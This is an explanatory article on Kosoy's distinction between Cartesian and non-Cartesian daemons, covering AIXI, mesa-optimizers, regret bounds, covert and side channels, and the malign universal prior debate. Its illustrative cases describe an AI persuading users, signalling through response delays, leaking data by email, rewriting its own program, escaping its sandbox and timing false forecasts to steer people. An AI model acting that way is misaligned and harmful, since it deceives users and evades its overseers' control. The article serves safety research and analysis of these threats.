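# Cartesian and Non-Cartesian Daemons: Attacks Through an AI's Permitted Outputs and Attacks on the Machine That Runs It

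## What a daemon is and why the agent is drawn apart from its world

In AI safety research, a daemon is an unwanted process inside an AI system that pursues a goal the system's designers did not choose. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy classifies daemons by how they do harm. A Cartesian daemon does harm through the outputs the system is permitted to produce, such as text on a screen, while the computer behaves exactly as its designers assumed. A non-Cartesian daemon bypasses those outputs, for example by exploiting a flaw in the operating system or a physical side effect of the computation. The distinction matters in practice because mathematical guarantees about AI systems normally cover only their outputs. A strong enough guarantee could rule out harm from every Cartesian daemon and still leave the machine open to a non-Cartesian one.

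Both terms take their name from a picture in which the agent and its world are separate things.

### The agent and its environment

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, usually divide the world into an agent and its environment, which is everything else. At each step, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Nothing else passes between them. The agent can use the whole history so far to choose its next action, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

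The clearest case is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. His introduction to it, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, makes only one assumption about the environment, that some computable probability distribution generates it. AIXI isn't told which one, so it considers them all. Each candidate is a hypothesis, a model of the world that gives a probability to every percept given the agent's actions. One example is "the reward always equals the action just taken, 0 or 1", which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses as its simplest possible environment.

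A prior is the set of weights that the hypotheses carry before any evidence comes in. AIXI's prior favours simplicity, and it measures simplicity by the length of the computer program that generates the percepts. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so a 10-bit hypothesis starts out with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Up to a constant factor, the probability that AIXI gives to a run of percepts e₁…eₜ after the actions a₁…aₜ is

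ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over every program p that outputs those percepts when it receives those actions. As real percepts arrive, the programs that predicted something else drop out of the sum. AIXI then looks ahead. For each action open to it, it averages the total future reward over the remaining programs, on the assumption that it will also choose well at every later step, and it takes the action with the highest average.

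No computer can run this calculation. Hutter's review, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), presents AIXI more as a formal definition than as an algorithm, but also as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his). Theorists, including those who think AIXI is wrong in important ways, use it as a reference point.

The word "Cartesian" comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different kinds of thing but affect each other. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it models itself as acting on the environment from outside, with a policy (its rule for choosing actions) that no event in the environment can overwrite. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. In this comparison, the Cartesian boundary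 is the line between the player and the game. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and find the same assumption throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

No machine that anyone could build is separate from its world in this way. A real AI system is a program on a physical computer, and that computer is part of the world the program acts on. The world can therefore affect the agent without going through its percepts, as when an intruder alters the program or a power cut stops it. The agent can also affect the world without taking an action, because its processor draws current, gives off heat and takes a measurable time to do its work. Kosoy has pointed out that every reinforcement-learning set-up ignores such effects of running the agent's algorithm.

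Other agents in the world can also cause problems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is more powerful than any environment in its list of hypotheses, so if the world contains a second AIXI, the true description of that world is not on the list. Demski and Garrabrant add that a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case it is no longer clear which events count as the agent's inputs and outputs.

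One possible repair is to have the agent predict its own actions with the same rules it uses for percepts. Wyeth and Hutter showed that if an adversary picks the actions, the repaired agent can fail to become confident even of the rule that the reward equals the action. With a standard correction to its probabilities, however, it does come to predict every deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether the agent would ever choose the troublesome actions by itself. More radical theories, including one of Kosoy's, drop the boundary between agent and world altogether, but most proofs about learning algorithms still assume it.

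### How a search can produce a daemon

Designers of a machine-learning system specify a score and a search procedure instead of writing the system's behaviour line by line. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network little by little to improve the score. The search keeps whatever scores well, however the network achieves the score.

For some tasks, one effective approach is to plan by generating possible moves, predicting where each leads, and choosing the best by some criterion. A search for good policies may therefore settle on a network that itself runs a search. That network's criterion only has to agree with the designers' score on the training tasks. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every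 door is red. Aiming for doors and aiming for red things earn the same score throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may skillfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

The older name for the outcome of such a search was "optimization daemon". Arbital's article *Optimization daemons*, which probably dates from 2016 according to the wiki entry *mesa optimization*, uses natural selection as its main example. Selection favoured genes that spread, and in the process produced human brains, which plan for their own goals. People use contraception, although natural selection "scored" their ancestors on reproduction. In the article's terms, humans are daemons of natural selection. The article also describes a hypothetical AI that optimises one of its internal parts so heavily that the part takes over and pursues something that used to correlate with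 the amount of free memory.

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the word "daemon". They found it potentially misleading, because its origin in discussions of humans and evolution made it sound too human. They call the outer search, such as gradient descent, the base optimizer. If the learned model also runs a search, they call that model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". A system counts as an optimizer only if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the cap runs no search and its designer did the searching.

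"Daemon" and "mesa-optimizer" differ slightly in meaning. A mesa-optimizer that happens to pursue exactly the goal its designers wanted is not a daemon. Hubinger and colleagues also insist that a mesa-optimizer is the trained network as a whole, not a smaller agent that has emerged within it. Kosoy's daemons are intelligent agents "simulated, within some degree of fidelity, inside the AI's reasoning process". They arise most naturally in a search for good predictors. A hypothesis may forecast well by modelling a whole world, and that world may contain an agent with a reason to tamper with the forecasts. Kosoy regards such malign hypotheses as the form that a misaligned mesa-optimizer takes in a system that reasons by weighing hypotheses. "Daemon" is useful here because it covers both the trained network with the wrong goal and the agent inside a hypothesis.

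In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that lead a learning algorithm to produce mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood. Kosoy's approach aims for guarantees that hold whether or not a daemon is present, so it does not require knowing those conditions first.

### Regret, traps and what a proof covers

Those guarantees come from learning theory, the mathematical study of how well an algorithm can do in an environment it does not know in advance. Performance is usually measured by regret, which is the reward the algorithm could have expected if it had known the environment from the start, minus the reward it can actually expect. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret. For example, if the regret over T steps never exceeds √T, the algorithm loses at most 100 points over 10,000 steps. That is an average of at most 0.01 points per step, and this limit shrinks as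 T grows.

Most proofs of this kind let the agent make mistakes and recover. A trap is a state from which the agent can never return to good performance, such as the bottom of a cliff for a robot that has driven off the edge. Kosoy's overview of her programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), uses a pair of environments to show why traps rule out ordinary bounds. In one, action A leads to a state that gives 1 point per step for ever, and action B leads to a state that gives nothing for ever. In the other, the effects are swapped. The agent cannot tell the two apart before its first move. If it picks A, it loses everything in the second environment. If it tosses a coin, it can expect to lose half the available points in either environment, or T/2 over T steps, so the loss per step never falls. AIXI's hypotheses include pairs like this, so AIXI has no regret bound over them, even though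 by definition it does as well as possible on average under its own prior.

Traps also offer a partial way to model the physical machine. In Kosoy's treatment, any event that destroys the agent or rewrites its code can count as the environment entering an inescapable state, with a reward equal to the expected value of the world carrying on without the agent. But the agent cannot learn about such a state by visiting it, because after the first visit it can no longer use what it learned. The method also covers only the world's effects on the machine and leaves out how running the machine affects the world.

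That second gap arises because a regret bound represents the agent only as a policy, and the environment only as a rule that gives the probability of each percept after a series of actions. Expected reward depends only on these two things. Two programs that choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every situation therefore have the same regret, even if one is a lookup table and the other contains a planner with its own aims.

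The bound does not depend on what happens inside the program. This is a strength against daemons that work through outputs, because nobody has to find the daemon or foresee its plan. If every sequence of outputs that leads to disaster would push regret above the proven limit, the bound excludes them all, including the ones no one has thought of. But the formula also leaves out timing, heat and the contents of memory. The proof assumes what may be called the software model, in which a computer turns inputs into outputs and has no other effects. If computing changes the world in some other way, the theorem remains true but no longer describes the actual machine.

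Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She thinks a proof is still useful because it reduces a vague worry to a definite list of assumptions, which people must then check against the actual system, using physics and other fields where necessary.

### Where the two terms come from

The distinction comes from the 2018 research agenda in which Kosoy first set out her programme, which has a section on "taming" daemons. She wrote that Cartesian daemons are dangerous even when the boundary between the AI and the rest of the universe is perfect. They act through the "legitimate" output channels, and the computation in the hardware continues to match the software model that the designers assumed. Non-Cartesian daemons "rely on violations of the Cartesian boundary". Kosoy named two ways to violate it: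 exploiting physical side effects of the computation, or hacking the AI from the inside so that the software model fails, for instance by breaking through a layer meant to keep parts of the software apart. She added that a single daemon might use both kinds of attack, so strictly speaking the terms classify attacks, and "a Cartesian daemon" is shorthand for a daemon insofar as it uses Cartesian attacks.

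In the agenda, the regret bounds meant to show that the AI is aligned in general are also meant to address Cartesian attacks. For non-Cartesian attacks, Kosoy hoped to use encryption that would let the computer work on data it cannot read, along with formal checks on the physical machine.

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, explained Kosoy's work for readers with little mathematics and described the contrast as one between intended and unintended output channels. The intended channel might be an interface that displays the AI's answers on a monitor. His examples of unintended channels were an operating-system bug that lets the AI out of its sandbox (the restricted space in which it runs) and onto the internet, and memory chips manipulated to emit radio signals. He observed that Kosoy's guarantees cover only what leaves through the intended channel, so some other method has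 to deal with the rest. His own doubts about her programme concerned the intended channel, which he thought was the harder part of the problem.

Byrnes's wording is easier to picture, but Kosoy's definition is somewhat wider. Under Kosoy's definition, a process that rewrote the program behind the permitted outputs would count as non-Cartesian because it would break the software model, even if every harmful message then appeared on the monitor as usual.

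## How to tell the two kinds apart

An attack is Cartesian if the harm reaches the world through the permitted output channel and the software model holds throughout. If either condition fails, the attack is non-Cartesian. Where the harm appears therefore does not determine which kind of attack caused it.

### A small formal version

The notation here is an illustration, much simpler than Kosoy's own mathematics. Suppose a program is supposed to calculate a function f, which turns an input x into an output y. Running it on a particular machine also leaves a physical trace t, which includes how long the run took, how much heat and radiation the machine gave off, and which memory cells it used. Write G(y, t) for the effect on the world. The software model then makes two claims:

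y = f(x), and

G(y, t) = G(y, t′) for any two traces t and t′.

If the second claim is true, the effect depends only on y, so a simpler function g(y) can describe it. Corrupting the program makes the first claim false, and sending a message through the machine's heat or timing makes the second false.

The trace can vary a great deal with the data. *Side-Channels* (Hähnel, 2026), a lecture on operating systems, gives the example of converting images to PNG, which may take 1 second or 17 seconds depending on the image, so someone who can only time the conversion still learns something about the image.

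Taken literally, the second claim is false of every real computer, because every computer at least warms the room slightly, and that is an effect on the world. Safety arguments need a weaker claim. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the task requires. A warmer room does not matter if nothing can turn the warmth into harm. But even a small effect can be harmful. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that a program can signal to another program on the same computer by slightly slowing the computer down. With a suitable code, any nonzero effect can carry the message reliably, though it may take a long time.

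### What a 1% guarantee leaves open

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm through y is at most 1% while the software model holds. Let p be the unknown probability of harm through t, including harm that follows from a corrupted program. Then

P(harm) ≤ 1% + p.

The total probability of harm is at most the proof's limit on harm through y plus p, the probability of harm by the other route. This holds even if the two routes aren't independent, because the probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If the proof's limit is 1% and p is 0.1%, the total is at most 1.1%. If p is 30%, the limit on the total rises to 31%. If nobody knows anything about p, it could be as high as 100%, and the proof puts no limit on the total. Improving the proof doesn't help, because even a limit of one in a million on harm through y leaves a limit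 of one in a million plus p on the total.

Ord and colleagues give the general form of the argument. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that a given safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. In their example, this is one in a billion. Suppose the reasoning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would make the chance of catastrophe one in a thousand. The true probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The 1% + p limit uses the same formula, with A now meaning that the software model holds. P(X | A)P(A) is at most 1%, and P(X | not A)P(not A) is p.

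They also split soundness into the adequacy of the background theory, the adequacy of the model built on it, and the correctness of the calculations. Checking a proof line by line addresses only the calculations. The software model belongs to the second part, and it can fail without any daemon. One of their examples of error is the flaw discovered in Intel's Pentium chip in the 1990s. It made arithmetic less reliable on 3 to 5 million processors, so y = f(x), in the notation above, was false on those machines.

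The correction matters most when the proven limit is very low. An extra 0.001 percentage points barely changes a 10% risk but doubles a 0.001% risk. As a guarantee about outputs improves, a larger share of the remaining uncertainty comes from the machine.

One remedy Ord and colleagues suggest is a second, independent argument, because two independent arguments are less likely to fail together. For an AI system, that could mean separate evidence about the hardware and the operating system. But their main test case was the risk of an accident at the Large Hadron Collider, and a daemon that plans, unlike a particle collider, might search for flaws in the argument for its safety. Blocking the daemon's harmful outputs could also give it more reason to look for another route, so an estimate of p made before the outputs were blocked may be too low afterwards.

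### The substitution test

The definitions suggest testing whether an attack would still work if the same function f ran on a different machine. The new machine would give the same outputs for the same inputs but have a different processor, memory layout, operating system and speed, so y would stay the same while t changed. The rest of the world would also stay the same, including the people who read the outputs. An attack that still works under these conditions is Cartesian, while one that disappears depended on the implementation and is non-Cartesian.

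The replacement could be something other than an electronic computer, such as a vast lookup table or a room full of clerks who work out f with pencil and paper. The clerks would eventually produce the same persuasive letter as the original machine, but not the radio signals from its memory chips.

Replacing the machine once can prove that an attack is non-Cartesian. If the attack's result changes while the outputs and the surroundings stay the same, only the trace can explain the difference. An attack that still works could also be non-Cartesian, because the new machine might have the same flaw as the old one, as two computers with the same model of processor probably would. A Cartesian attack has to work on every machine that correctly calculates f.

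The test must also run the same function rather than replay a recording of the output. Suppose a daemon overwrites part of the AI's program, and the altered program then prints a harmful message. A machine that correctly calculates the designers' function f would never print that message, so the attack is non-Cartesian. Copying the message onto another screen could make the attack look Cartesian, because the message would be just as harmful there.

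If the program makes random choices, the comparison should use the same random numbers on both machines. Otherwise an attack might disappear just because the program chose a different output.

### Five cases

Persuasive text is the simplest case. Suppose an AI writes a message that talks its reader into handing over a password. The same words from another machine would persuade the same reader, so the attack is Cartesian. A message hidden in the choice of words is also Cartesian, because the wording is part of y.

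Text that exploits a flaw in the program displaying it is harder to classify, because the answer depends on where the designers put the boundary between the machine and the world. Suppose the AI outputs a string that a buggy viewer program runs as instructions. If the boundary lies where the text leaves the AI's program, the viewer is part of the world, and its bug is one of the facts that g describes. Replacing the AI's machine leaves the viewer unchanged, so the same string still triggers the bug and the attack is Cartesian. If the boundary is at the screen, the output is whatever a person can read there, and the viewer is part of the machine. The substitution then replaces the viewer too, and one without the bug would only show some odd characters. In this case the attack is non-Cartesian, because it depends on breaking the assumption that the viewer only displays text.

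A daemon could also send information through response delays. Its answers are harmless, but it waits slightly longer before some than others, and an accomplice who times them can read a message in the pattern. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe timing channels as carrying information by when something happens rather than what happens. If the machine released every answer ten seconds after the question, the text would be the same but the message would be lost. The attack is therefore non-Cartesian under the usual picture of reinforcement learning, in which steps have an order but no duration. Designers could instead make the sending time part of the output, as they might for a program that trades shares. A machine with different delays would then produce different outputs, so the same pattern of delays would be a Cartesian attack.

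The fourth case is an approved tool used beyond its intended scope. Suppose an AI has permission to send emails so that it can arrange meetings, and it emails a company's customer list to a stranger. Any machine that calculates the same function would send the same email, so the attack is Cartesian. An output counts as permitted if the interface accepts it. Byrnes's phrase "intended output channel" can mislead on this point, because the designers intended the channel but not this use of it. The permitted channel can be very wide. Krebs on Security (2026) describes AI assistants that have access to a user's computer, files and online services and can automate almost any task.

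An attack can involve both kinds if the tool can reach the machine that runs the AI. Suppose the AI uses an approved file editor to alter its own program. The instruction to the editor is a permitted output, so the first step is Cartesian. Once the program has changed, the machine no longer calculates f, and the harm that follows is non-Cartesian. A regret bound could still cover the first step if the loss of the original program counted as a trap.

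Finally, a program may corrupt neighbouring memory. In the software model, each program writes only to its own part of the memory. A machine that enforced this separation would calculate the same f without the damage, so the attack is non-Cartesian. If the damaged memory belonged to another program, the trace has affected the world directly, and G no longer depends on y alone. If it held part of the AI's own program, y may also no longer equal f(x).

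### When the description of the boundary is wrong

Several of these answers depend on what the designers count as an output. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes actions, observations, environmental states and internal states. Actions and observations cross the boundary between the internal and environmental states. A physical leak is an internal state that changes an environmental state without an action in between. But the designers decide what belongs to each type, and the same memory cell could be an internal state in one description and an environmental state in another. *Embedded Agency* notes that traditional models assume the agent's functional relationship with its environment is known. For a real machine, the designers have to specify that relationship and may specify it incorrectly.

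Suppose a design document lists text as the AI's only output, but nobody has noticed that the computer contains a working wireless card. A daemon could send messages through the card without breaking into anything. One could argue that it would cross no boundary, because the AI's actual boundary always included the card.

Kosoy's definition suggests instead that an attack can be non-Cartesian even if the software model was already wrong. The definition refers to the model that the designers assumed, and a proof based on that model fails whether or not the daemon is what made the model false. Attacks through physical side effects usually exploit something the model left out. For example, a processor gives off heat whether or not it contains a daemon, and a daemon can use that heat to send signals. If exploiting an already wrong model never counted as a breach, most attacks through side effects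 would no longer count as non-Cartesian.

Not every wrong assumption should count as a breach. If it did, persuasive text would become a non-Cartesian attack whenever designers had underestimated how easily people can be persuaded. The term would then cover anything that made a safety proof fail, not just attacks on the machine.

The formal version suggests a reasonable way to classify attacks, by the mistake each one depends on. An attack is non-Cartesian if it depends on a mistake about which function the machine calculates, which of its effects belong to y, or whether t matters. The wireless card is an example. An attack is still Cartesian if it depends on a mistake about g, which is what the outputs do after they leave the machine. For example, the designers might believe that the email tool can reach only colleagues when it can reach anyone, and an attack that depends on this mistake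 is Cartesian.

A proof therefore may not cover an attack even if the attack is Cartesian. A regret bound applies only to the environments its assumptions include. If those assumptions exclude every world in which the email tool reaches strangers, the proof may not rule out the leak, even though the software model is true.

Designers can also move the boundary on purpose. If they add response times to y, harm through delays moves out of p and into the part that the proof has to limit. This may be worthwhile, but the delays are no safer until someone extends the proof to cover them. If y included every physical effect of the computer, nothing would be left in the trace, and the proof would need an accurate model of the entire machine.

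### Threat models, side channels and covert channels

Security engineers normally begin with a threat model, which sets out what an attacker can do and which parts of a system the defenders trust. A security proof holds only within its threat model, just as a regret bound holds only within its software model. In many threat models, the attacker is outside the system and wants to get in, whereas a daemon is already inside a program that people run for its outputs.

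The closest parallel is what Lampson called the confinement problem. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and does not want it to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks by channel. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can write data for its owner to read later. Legitimate channels are ones the program is supposed to use. His example is the bill, since the owner must receive a copy and the program could encode data in the amount. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed, are not meant for communication.

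The doctored bill corresponds to a Cartesian attack (Kosoy also calls the permitted channels "legitimate"), and signals through the computer's speed correspond to a non-Cartesian one. Storage could be either kind, depending on whether writing files is a permitted output. Lampson also observed that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its incorrect results, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. Similarly, a log of an AI's messages would contain a manipulative letter but would not show a pattern of delays unless it also recorded when each message was sent.

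Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, which is a good reason to treat p as unknown instead of assuming it is small. He proposed that the customer should determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For covert channels, the system might have to slow the program down or add spurious activity. Where this is too inefficient, he suggested accepting some leakage and limiting the amount.

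According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that closing storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency only slightly, while closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably. His point about legitimate channels does not apply well to AI. A customer can calculate the correct bill in advance from published prices and reject any other amount, but a user who could work out an AI's answer in advance would not need the AI. Restricting the format of the answers would reduce the potential for harm, but it would also make them less useful.

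Later usage separates covert channels from side channels. Hähnel defines a side channel as an unintended source of information about the data a system is processing, and a covert channel as an unintended means of communication between two cooperating programs. A daemon that signals to an accomplice through response delays is using a covert channel. If it times its accesses to shared memory to work out another program's encryption key, it is using a side channel, because the other program is not cooperating. "Side channel" can also mean any unintended physical or timing effect that carries information, whether or not the sender cooperates.

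A side channel can also lead to harm through a permitted output. Suppose the daemon learns the encryption key from the timing and then prints it on the screen. The key was not part of x, so a machine that calculated f from x alone could not have obtained it. The attack is therefore non-Cartesian, even though the harmful text appeared where text was supposed to appear.

Not every non-Cartesian attack is a side channel or a covert channel. Those channels carry information, but a program that overwrites another program's memory does damage even if nobody learns anything from it.

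*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots controlled by large AI models, offers a different rule for attacks with several steps. It classifies each attack by the first trust boundary the attacker compromises, and records the later steps and the final damage separately. If someone puts up a sign with malicious instructions and the robot reads it correctly but obeys it, the survey classifies the attack under the robot's physical surroundings, even if it ends in a dangerous movement.

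A similar rule could help designers choose a defence against a daemon. If the first step is a string of text that takes over the viewer, a strong enough limit on outputs could prevent the whole attack. If the first step is memory corruption, a proof about the outputs of f gives no protection, because the machine may no longer be calculating f. But Liu and colleagues classify a backdoor planted during training as an attack on the model's supply chain, whatever triggers it later. By the same principle, a daemon that arose in training would be classified under training, whether it went on to write persuasive text or to corrupt memory. To separate Cartesian from non-Cartesian attacks, the rule would therefore have to classify a daemon's attack by the first boundary the daemon crosses on its way out.

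## How a daemon attacks through permitted outputs

A daemon that keeps to the permitted output channel has to do harm with outputs that look ordinary, such as a forecast, a list of numbers or a chat message. The most detailed account of how this could happen concerns forecasts, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in a 2016 essay on the universal prior (also called the Solomonoff prior). This is AIXI's prior, which favours short programs, applied to prediction alone. Christiano argued that some of the simplest programs that match an AI's observations would contain agents with a motive to make the AI's predictions go wrong.

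### How an agent gets inside a hypothesis

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument with an AI that predicts what a person will type next. One program that makes this prediction simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then picks out the typing. The second program takes vastly more computation, but running time doesn't affect the prior. It could also be shorter than the first, because the beginning of the universe may take fewer bits to describe than a furnished room with a person in it. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types. If that other universe is simple enough, the third program could be shorter still.

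Very simple rules can produce a rich world. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Programmers who compete to write short code have written it in as few as 6 bytes in one language. Xu guesses that another 8 bytes could describe a starting pattern from which intelligent life would develop, and that 2 more could specify which cell to read and how often. He estimates a total of about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. He thinks an AI making an important decision would have at least a million bytes of observations to explain, so the code that produces the agents would be a very small part of any program that explained them.

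The agents study their universe, find that its laws are simple, and conclude that programs like theirs carry weight in the universal prior. They want influence in other worlds, and they can get it wherever someone acts on predictions made with that prior. So they look for the places in their universe that a short program would be most likely to read, such as the cells near the starting pattern, and write forecasts there. At first the forecasts are correct, because a program that gets one wrong drops out of the prior. When an important decision depends on the next forecast, the agents write a false one. Xu suggests that the decision might be which program to write and run next, in which case the agents could get people to run one that serves the agents' goals.

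The agents can ignore worlds where nobody uses the prior, and worlds where the version in use gives the agents' own universe a long description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a version that suits the agents, and that about one decision in a thousand is important enough to bother with. Concentrating on those cases would multiply the agents' weight there by 10⁹ to 10¹², which is equivalent to about 30 to 40 bits of program length. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* calls this the "anthropic update", because the agents reason from the fact that someone is feeding the sequence to a predictor with a particular prior.

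### A worked example with a ten-bit lead

Let H be an honest hypothesis and M a malign one. Bayes' rule gives the odds of M against H after each round of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | M) / P(evidence | H).

If M is 10 bits shorter than H, it starts with odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. For the first 1,000 rounds, the two hypotheses give the same probability to everything that happens, so the fraction is 1 every time and the odds stay at 1,024 to 1. They would stay there after any number of such rounds, because evidence changes the odds only when the two hypotheses give it different probabilities.

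In round 1,001, H predicts a 0 and M predicts a 1. If these are the only two hypotheses, the AI gives the 1 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. The true answer is 0, so the AI discards M and uses only H from then on, but anyone who relied on the forecast has already acted.

The agents could keep M ahead after their first lie by hedging. If M gives the false answer a probability of 99% and the true one 1%, its odds fall by a factor of 100, to about 10 to 1. M is still ahead, so the agents can lie again, and the AI will believe the second lie with about 90% confidence. After that the odds are about 10 to 1 against M, and it has lost most of its influence. The ten-bit lead therefore limits how much the agents can lie.

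The correction may also come late. *Some problems with making induction benign* describes people who ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. They can use the forecast at once, but they have to wait a year for the true answer. If the forecast concerns the users' own behaviour, the correction may never come. If users ask which program they will run next and then run the one the AI names, they make the forecast true, and M has steered them without making a mistake.

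This attack is Cartesian, because the false forecast follows correctly from the AI's prior and its evidence.

### Why a limit on total errors is little comfort

A Bayesian predictor does have a strong guarantee when it predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s that a deterministic program can generate. Its number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. This is a result of Hutter's, cited in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015).

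A simplified version of the proof shows where the limit comes from. Consider only deterministic programs, with a total weight of at most 1, and let the predictor always choose the bit that has more weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that now drop out. After m mistakes, no more than 2⁻ᵐ of the weight can be left. If the true program has K bits, its weight is 2⁻ᴷ, and it never drops out because it is never wrong. Therefore

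2⁻ᴷ ≤ 2⁻ᵐ, so m ≤ K.

If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs. The proof works whether or not the mixture contains malign hypotheses, so the bound looks like a defence against them.

However, the bound limits only the number of mistakes, not their timing or the harm they do. A weather forecaster who made 1,000 mistakes scattered over a million days would have an excellent record. But an agent that can choose when the mistakes happen will save them for the rounds where the most is at stake. If a single false forecast leads the system into a trap, everything would be lost, even if that were the only mistake in a million rounds. A useful defence therefore has to limit the harm that one output can do.

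### Are malign hypotheses really simpler?

The example assumed that M was 10 bits shorter than H, and much of the debate is about whether that could be true. One objection is that M should be longer than H, since it seems to be an honest predictor with an added instruction to lie in round 1,001. Xu replies that M contains no such instruction. It describes only the laws of a universe, a starting pattern and a place to read. The agents that develop in that universe think of the lie themselves, so the lie adds nothing to the program's length.

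Cohen and Hutter make a more serious objection in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They call Christiano's reasoning the "Cartesian Demon Argument", after the deceiver that Descartes imagined, so "Cartesian" does not have quite the same sense as in Kosoy's work. They point out that the agents need some rule for choosing which worlds to imitate, and that a program could apply the same rule directly, without the agents. The explanation "this sequence is a sample from the important and exploitable worlds" should then be shorter than "this sequence comes from agents who sample the important and exploitable worlds". The agents also have to find the right sensor on the right planet, which should take as many bits as it does under the honest hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with agents were simpler, people should believe that a demon had produced their own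 lifetime of observations.

Defenders of Christiano's argument reply that the direct version has to include a definition of "important". The agents don't need to be given one, because they want influence and can work out which predictions matter. On this view, the dispute depends on whether defining importance takes more bits than specifying a universe whose inhabitants would discover a definition.

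In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy discusses how many bits a hypothesis needs to locate the sensor. A Cartesian agent such as AIXI looks for the simplest explanation of its own observations, so an honest hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and a "bridge rule" that specifies where in the universe the agent's inputs come from. The simulators can make their own bridge rule very short by displaying the agent's point of view in the simplest part of their universe that they control. Cohen and Hutter would answer that the simulators must first pick out that point of view from all the others. Both sides are estimating the lengths of programs that nobody has written, so the sign of the ten-bit difference remains a guess.

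It also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls this a well-known problem for the universal prior and notes the usual response that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. Leike and Hutter point out that changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant. But Xu observes that the constant can be large, so another language might put H ahead of M. Convergence also would not help in the example, because the first 1,000 rounds leave the odds unchanged.

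Another objection is that no computer can calculate the universal prior. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, argues that agents inside a program therefore can't use the prior or simulate anyone else who does, so it is unclear how they could search for worlds that use it. According to one reply to the post, agents can understand a calculation well enough to influence it even if they can't carry it out, because the same problem usually has many algorithms of very different efficiency. The objection is stronger for real systems. A commenter in a later discussion said that any robot built to use this kind of prediction would need an approximation, and the malign prior argument may or may not apply to that.

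The later discussion followed Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the paper about AIXI's failures, had come to take the argument more seriously. He noted that the universal prior has no built-in tendency to expect that the predictor is a computer inside the world. He thinks a cautious designer should expect someone to be able to exploit this mistake about the real world, but he still has many reservations about whether the attack works.

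Almost all of this debate is in blog posts. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts, published between 2018 and 2025, and Cohen and Hutter say that none of the arguments they rebut has been peer-reviewed.

### Does the argument apply to neural networks?

Engineers train neural networks rather than run the universal prior, and these networks have a fixed number of adjustable weights and limited time to produce each output. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that fitting a network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways people would not endorse. Xu reports that Christiano also claims this implicit prior may generalise catastrophically, by roughly the same reasoning he applies to the universal prior.

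The time limit is the main reason for doubt, because no network can simulate a universe for billions of years before it answers. Xu discusses a "speed prior", which gives less weight to programs that run longer. This should count heavily against hypotheses in which a civilisation has to evolve, learn physics and simulate other worlds before it makes any useful forecast. But Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, has argued that even fast programs could be malign. A quick way to solve a classification problem might be to search for a network that solves it and then run that network. Searching for the fastest such network would take longer. The fastest program overall could therefore use a slower network, with spare computation that a daemon could use.

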